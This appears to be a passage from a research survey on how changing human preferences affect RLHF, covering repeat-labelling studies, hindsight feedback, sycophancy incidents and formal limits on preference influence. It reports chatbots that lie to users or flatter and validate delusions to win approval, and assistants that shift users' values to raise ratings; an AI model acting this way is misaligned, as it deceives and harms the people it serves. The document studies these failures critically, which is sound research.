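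Pooling is less harmful when a judge's moods vary at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned reward ranks alternatives by average utility if the deviations from each alternative's average are independent and follow the same distribution, under a mild condition on its shape. The deviations aren't independent when a judge turns against careful handling, because she then scores every careful clip lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, since a choice doesn't show how strongly the judge prefers one clip to the other.

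A Borda count over many judges at least resembles an election, but when the labels come from one judge whose preferences change, the number of votes for each preference state depends on the labelling schedule. That is a poor reason to give one state more influence than another.

### How often people change their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the repeat-labelling studies. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependants and past crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a random order.

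On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less closely the two models matched, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The earlier study *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) used up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time on controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on uncontroversial ones. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. The models used to compare different people drew on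 data from all of each person's sessions, which probably made them more accurate, so the gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

Even an expert's labels can change systematically. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were similar but began one step apart.

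Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two texts on a five-point scale and rated some pairs again after a substantial delay. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point.

None of these studies used clips of an agent's behaviour. Choosing who gets a kidney involves difficult trade-offs, whereas the 2017 contractors had written criteria and mostly looked for visible events. Their answers were probably more like people's answers to the uncontroversial kidney questions than to the controversial ones.

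### Telling change from error

Inconsistent answers alone are weak evidence that preferences have changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge whose reward function never changes still goes against her usual answer 20% of the time when two clips differ in total reward by 1.4, and 6% of the time when they differ by 2.75. Random choice under fixed preferences could therefore produce the whole range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found.

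Repeating pairs both within and between sessions would help distinguish random errors from lasting changes of mind. Random errors should be about equally common in both cases, while lasting changes should produce more disagreement between sessions. Keswani and colleagues collected both kinds of repeat, but their stability score combines them. They also found that session models diverge over time, which is better evidence of change, though the effect is small.

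Random errors produce disagreements in both directions, whereas a judge who comes to value speed should shift towards quick clips in many different pairs. A model fitted to her later answers should then predict her new answers better than one fitted to her earlier answers.

Boerstler and colleagues tested for slips in the larger experiment by asking people to confirm each choice. People went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so they rarely pressed the wrong button. On controversial pairs, their unusual answers took 11–14 seconds on average, compared with 9–10 seconds for their usual ones. People were also less stable in their answers when the two patients had similar scores. These results suggest that answers changed more because the choices were close than because people were careless.

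The researchers also simulated a judge who always followed a fixed set of rules. Models from different sessions of this judge agreed 89% of the time, compared with 80% for real people. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated judge made no random choices, so models of a person with fixed preferences who chose somewhat inconsistently would also agree less than 89% of the time.

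Even when a shift is real, its cause may be unclear. Many participants in the larger kidney study relied on fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A designer would probably want to ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one caused by clearer preferences, but both can produce the same choices. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons.

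Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also raise the possibility that the judge had no preference to begin with. They treat consistency over time as one sign of a genuine preference and suggest excluding or down-weighting answers that show no sign of one. In one dataset, removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of filter matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Filtering by consistency over time can also remove people who sincerely changed their minds.

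A statistical check can at least flag the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which learns a range of scores for each alternative instead of a single score. When they combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the visible input explained 53% of the variation, down from 89% and 77% for the separate datasets. A low share suggests that something hidden affects the answers, but it doesn't show whether that is a different judge, a change of mind or inconsistency.

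*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets often include timestamps, which researchers could use to look for changes over time. It says that the content a judge has already seen, time on task, breaks and workload are also relevant. With records of these, researchers could test whether a judge's answers change late in a work session and change back after a break, as they would if tiredness were the cause.

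### Remedies and the preferences they favour

Each remedy gives more weight to some moments than to others.

| Remedy | Preferences it favours |
|---|---|
| Calibrating judges against fixed examples | The standard set when the examples were chosen |
| Retraining on new labels | Those at the latest retraining |
| Weighting recent labels | Those near the end of labelling |
| Adapting to examples in context | Those expressed in the examples |

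The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. These checks make sense when judges apply someone else's criterion, as the 2017 contractors did. But if the aim is to learn what the judges themselves want, calibration can suppress changes in preference that the model should learn.

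Carroll and colleagues argue that learning a reward once and then optimising it resembles optimising the initial reward. Retraining updates the target, but the reward model becomes outdated again between updates, and retraining does not prevent lock-in. In the simulations of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, an assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fixed fraction of the way towards her present values at each step. If that fraction is a tenth and her values reverse, the estimate takes seven steps to change sign. The simulated assistant also pulls the user towards its estimate, so an outdated estimate can slow the change in her values.

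Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce the weight of older labels gradually. Their method trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and minimises

loss = −Σ w^(T − t − 1) log P(preferred response wins),

where t is the time of the label, T is the present and w is between 0 and 1. With w = 0.9, a label ten periods older than the newest has about a third of its weight. The 2017 limit of 3,000 labels is a cruder version of the same idea, in which a label has full weight until the method drops it.

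Down-weighting old labels helps if preferences drift, but otherwise it discards useful evidence and makes the estimate noisier. Son and colleagues report that their method beat standard training when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. But they simulated the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so the tests don't show how well the method tracks a real person's changing preferences. Recent labels may also be less reliable if the judge was tired at the end of a shift.

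In Carroll and colleagues' terms, they describe their target as a privileged reward, because it treats preferences at time T, when data collection ends, as the ones that matter. They say it also resembles initial reward, because people will use the finished model after T. Weighting recent labels therefore updates the target only to the end of data collection.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, avoid retraining by giving their model a small set of one person's comparisons, which it uses to predict that person's choice on a new pair. They prove that with choices alone, the predictions can remain wrong for some people however many examples the model receives. Adding response times fixes this in their setting, because a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Their proof covers a simple one-layer network, so other methods might still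 work with choices alone.

Sun and colleagues mention that one person's preferences can change, but their model gives each type of person a single reward function. The model could adapt to a change only if someone replaced the old examples with new ones. Alice's assistant would refuse to order fast food if her examples came from the day she asked for help eating well, but would place the order if they came from the day she changed her mind.

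## Immediate and delayed feedback for language models

When developers train a language model from comparisons, a judge usually chooses between two replies to the same prompt. She chooses right after reading them, before anyone has followed any advice they contain, so she may later change her opinion of the reply she chose.

### Tokens or turns

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A time step can therefore be either a token or a whole reply (one *turn* of a conversation). Carroll and colleagues use both definitions, so they list standard RLHF for language models under two targets.

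If each token is a step, a reply is a complete episode. The judge scores the whole reply according to the preferences she has when she finishes reading, so training resembles maximising final reward. This assumes that she starts reading every reply with the same preferences, which written guidelines for judges might help ensure.

If each turn is a step, a reply is a single action, and training ignores its effect on later turns. Carroll and colleagues call this target *myopic reward*. In a long conversation, the resulting model acts as if it makes a new plan at every turn and looks only one turn ahead.

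Both descriptions apply to the same procedure and the same labels. When each turn counts as a step, Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the judge scores a reply from her state before or after reading it. The later state seems the better match, because she can only answer after reading. If so, each reply gets the same score under both descriptions. Under either description, a reply that wins her over gets credit for doing so.

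A model that looks only one turn ahead can still infer from the prompt what the user would like to hear and adapt its reply, so it can still show *sycophancy*, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as affirming a user's view even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment.

### Rating turns or conversations

Carroll and colleagues also consider training on whole conversations. If the user rates each reply as it arrives and the model maximises the total, the target resembles current reward. If the user instead gives one rating at the end, and all conversations are equally long, the target resembles final reward.

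Suppose a user discusses a business plan with an assistant over four turns. At first she scores a flattering reply 4 and a candid one 2. After two candid replies she comes to value criticism, and from then on she scores candid replies 5 and flattering ones 4.

| Assistant | Scores as the replies arrive | Total | Total if she scores all four at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flattering | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 16 |
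| Always candid | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 14 | 20 |

An assistant trained one reply at a time flatters her, because a candid first reply loses 2 points and the benefit comes later. Training on the sum of the scores she gives during the conversation also favours flattery when the conversation lasts four turns, but it favours candour when it lasts seven or more. Training on her verdict at the end favours candour in any conversation of at least two turns. An assistant that maximised her initial preferences would flatter her in conversations of any length.

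The rating at the end works best here because most people would welcome the change in her. If the assistant had talked her into enjoying conspiracy theories, as in Bob's case, the same rating would have rewarded that too. Like a rating of a long clip, a single rating per conversation also doesn't show which reply earned it.

### Judging advice by its consequences

A judge may also change her mind because she finds out whether the advice was any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this case. In their model, a person consults a chatbot and then acts, and her utility U is the discounted sum of her rewards while she acts. They define two estimates of it:

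foresight value = expected U, given what she believes about the world after the conversation

hindsight value = expected U, given what a separate model of the world predicts

Her preferences are the same in both. Only the source of the beliefs differs, and the chatbot can influence hers by what it says.

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Buying the cheapest suitable set would be worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot says the cheapest set has 8K and she is 90% sure this is true, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 because the set lacks 8K. An honest chatbot would lead her to buy nothing, for a value of 0. The lie therefore scores higher than honesty if she gives feedback immediately, but lower if she gives it after finding out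 that the set is unsuitable.

A user gets hardly any reward from the conversation itself, so her immediate judgment of the chatbot depends almost entirely on the value she expects to follow. She is like a judge who compares clips by bootstrapped return, which is the reward within a clip plus the value expected after it, except that the chatbot can raise her expectation just by talking.

The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the judge simulated outcomes before it compares the two conversations. After each conversation, a simulated user makes a decision and a world model simulates the outcome. The world model may be inaccurate, but if its predictions don't depend on the chatbot's claims, the chatbot gains nothing by making those claims more positive.

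Liang and colleagues prove that with enough steps of hindsight, a judge's choices come arbitrarily close to those of a judge who sees all the consequences. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reward beyond N steps of hindsight can change the comparison by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps and 0.13 with 40. Showing consequences, like lengthening a clip, leaves the judge less to guess.

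### What the hindsight experiments found

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each task, the chatbot had access to the prices and eight features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. Utility was −1 if the user chose an option that failed their requirement, 0 if they chose nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A larger language model served as the user, the judge and the world model, and produced 11,000 comparisons per task.

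In the shopping task, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate feedback with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average utility was −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the utility to 0.18. When the chatbot's own, weaker model was used to simulate outcomes, the utility was still 0.12, which supports the argument that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

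The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and could return it.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
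| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. But the large gap in the other rows comes from a task that suits the method well. The researchers told participants what to want, such as 8K resolution, and a single fact determined whether a purchase succeeded. The consequences of career or marriage advice are much harder to simulate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulations may not capture complicated chains of events.

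Training on the shopping task only slightly affected sycophancy elsewhere. On a measure of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

### When the judge's values have changed

Feedback given in hindsight helps the television buyer because she still wants 8K when the set arrives. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case, in which developers train Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she does end up satisfied.

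The assistant could have done this in two ways. If it told her falsely that fried food is harmless, she would learn the truth from a bad blood test and rate the assistant lower. If it told no lies but led her to care less about her health, she could see the same blood test and still approve. Feedback in hindsight then amounts to final reward from a well-informed judge, and showing her more consequences would not change her rating, because she already knows about them and doesn't mind.

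Simulation offers a possible way round this, though Liang and colleagues didn't test it. Developers could show Alice the simulated outcome before she talks to the assistant. She would then know the consequences and judge them by preferences that the assistant had not affected. But that makes her initial preferences the target, which brings back the problem of lock-in. If she had good reasons to worry less about food, her earlier self might still give a lower rating to the assistant that helped her see them.

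### Approval that misled developers

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

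Before the release, a few users had tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the positive results. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, the effect of the ratings can't be separated from that of the other changes.

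In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Evaluating later should help where users discover that they received bad advice, but Alice's assistant would also do well on long-term satisfaction.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

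Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users would have rated the conversations differently if asked again. Others had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude validated, and had acted on them. Sharma and colleagues don't report what those users thought later, but someone who still believes the theory may well give the conversation another thumbs-up.

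*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, discusses reports of users whose delusions grew over long conversations. Some users said they were afraid or unsure of what was happening, while the assistant kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who read the exchanges afterwards thought that the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their beliefs. The relatives could see this partly because they had not been through the conversation themselves. A third-party judge has the same advantage over the user at any evaluation point.

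*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat. For the twelfth version, a reward model for user conversations scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%. Yet in a one-week test, the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers blame overfitting to the reward model, and the replies had also filled up with emojis. They now aim for the new replies to score higher about 60% of the time. This correction brings the model closer to what keeps people chatting, which is not necessarily what benefits them.

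None of these cases requires anyone's preferences to change. Many people enjoy agreement before and after a conversation, and if they favour it in their comparisons, the learned reward will be higher for replies that agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy whenever sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. For example, if sycophantic replies make up 20% of all the model's replies but 50% of the top-scoring tenth, training the model to imitate that tenth raises their share from 20% to 50%.

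Sycophancy can arise without human judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI judges scored replies against written criteria. When the criteria described supportiveness or courtesy in terms of validation and deference, training could make the model more agreeable. Delaying the scores would not help if the judges kept applying the same criteria. Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that approval can be a poor training signal, but weak evidence that models have changed what their judges value.

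### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting feedback both at the time of a conversation and after later events. Its browser extension, BITE, detects chatbot conversations on any of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, and asks the user for a rating. If she later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, BITE asks her to rate the conversation again. It can also ask for her browsing history from the time in between, which stays on her computer unless she agrees to share it.

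In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 such conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, the only statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Because the trial tested five kinds of rating, the chance that at least one would reach the 5% level by luck could be as high as 25%. More than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework, so the trial provides little evidence about personal advice.

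In interviews, participants mostly cited new information as their reason for reconsidering. One had read ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently told colleagues about it, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another said that the repeated questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, so being asked for feedback changed the standard she used to give it.

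The trial shows that developers can collect paired ratings from people's everyday use. Gebreegziabher and colleagues have not trained a model on these ratings, so it is still untested whether training on the later ones would produce a better assistant. BITE also does not decide which of two conflicting ratings is right, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice.

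### Requiring every preference state to agree

Instead of choosing an evaluation point, developers could limit what an assistant may do under any of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if, for every preference state θ the person could reach,

expected reward of the policy under θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under θ.

Their target *ParetoUD* selects a policy from those that pass this test. It picks one for which no other passing policy is at least as good under every preference state and better under at least one. Rewards learned for different states may have different overall levels, but this doesn't affect the test because it compares policies only within a preference state.

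In their example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three prefer either career to staying undecided. An assistant that follows ParetoUD may therefore encourage either career, even though this changes what Taylor wants.

The main objection, which Carroll and colleagues raise themselves, is that the test may permit only inaction, which always passes, because a single reachable preference state can rule out everything else. Like Pettigrew's test for nudges, it protects Bob but also stops Diana's trainer. An assistant that talks to someone about politics, religion or family could probably lead her to some state of mind from which she would reject almost any given reply.

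The test can also be too permissive. If giving no reply is scored as 0 in the business-plan example, the user prefers four flattering replies to silence both before and after she comes to value criticism. Candid replies pass as well. Flattery is better by her original preferences and candour is better by her later ones, so neither rules out the other and ParetoUD accepts both. Carroll and colleagues suggest studying voting rules or similar methods for choosing among the remaining policies.

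### Capping how far preferences may shift

*Constructive Alignment* agrees that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and regards influence on preferences as unavoidable. It sketches an assistant that pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being within several limits. The factual beliefs her preferences depend on must not become less accurate on average, which would rule out the lie about the television. She also must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back with her final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist would meet the second condition, so protecting him requires a third limit, *bounded influence*.

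Bounded influence limits how far the assistant can shift the user's preferences. The shift at step t is the distance between her average preference state with the assistant and her average state under a baseline policy. No single shift may exceed δ, and the sum of all shifts may not exceed a budget B.

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how much a user values criticism. Under the baseline it stays at 0.2, and with the assistant it rises by 0.05 per turn. Over four turns, its distances from the baseline are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50. With δ = 0.12, the assistant breaks the rule on the third turn, although the user's preferences never moved by more than 0.05 in a single turn. *Constructive Alignment* presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline. A lasting change also uses up the budget at every later step, so the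 rule restricts lasting lessons more than brief enthusiasms.

The formula compares averages, so it can miss some influence entirely. If an assistant were equally likely to push a user towards either of two opposite extremes, her average state could match the baseline, and the measured shift would then be zero.

The size of the budget also matters. Carroll and colleagues examined a rule similar to a budget of zero, which requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule was to do nothing.

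A larger budget permits a larger shift in preferences, but the measured size of any shift still depends on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A pupil's growing interest in mathematics could count as a large shift against the first baseline and none against the second. *Constructive Alignment* also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A cap measured from that baseline would limit how far an assistant could help that person change course.
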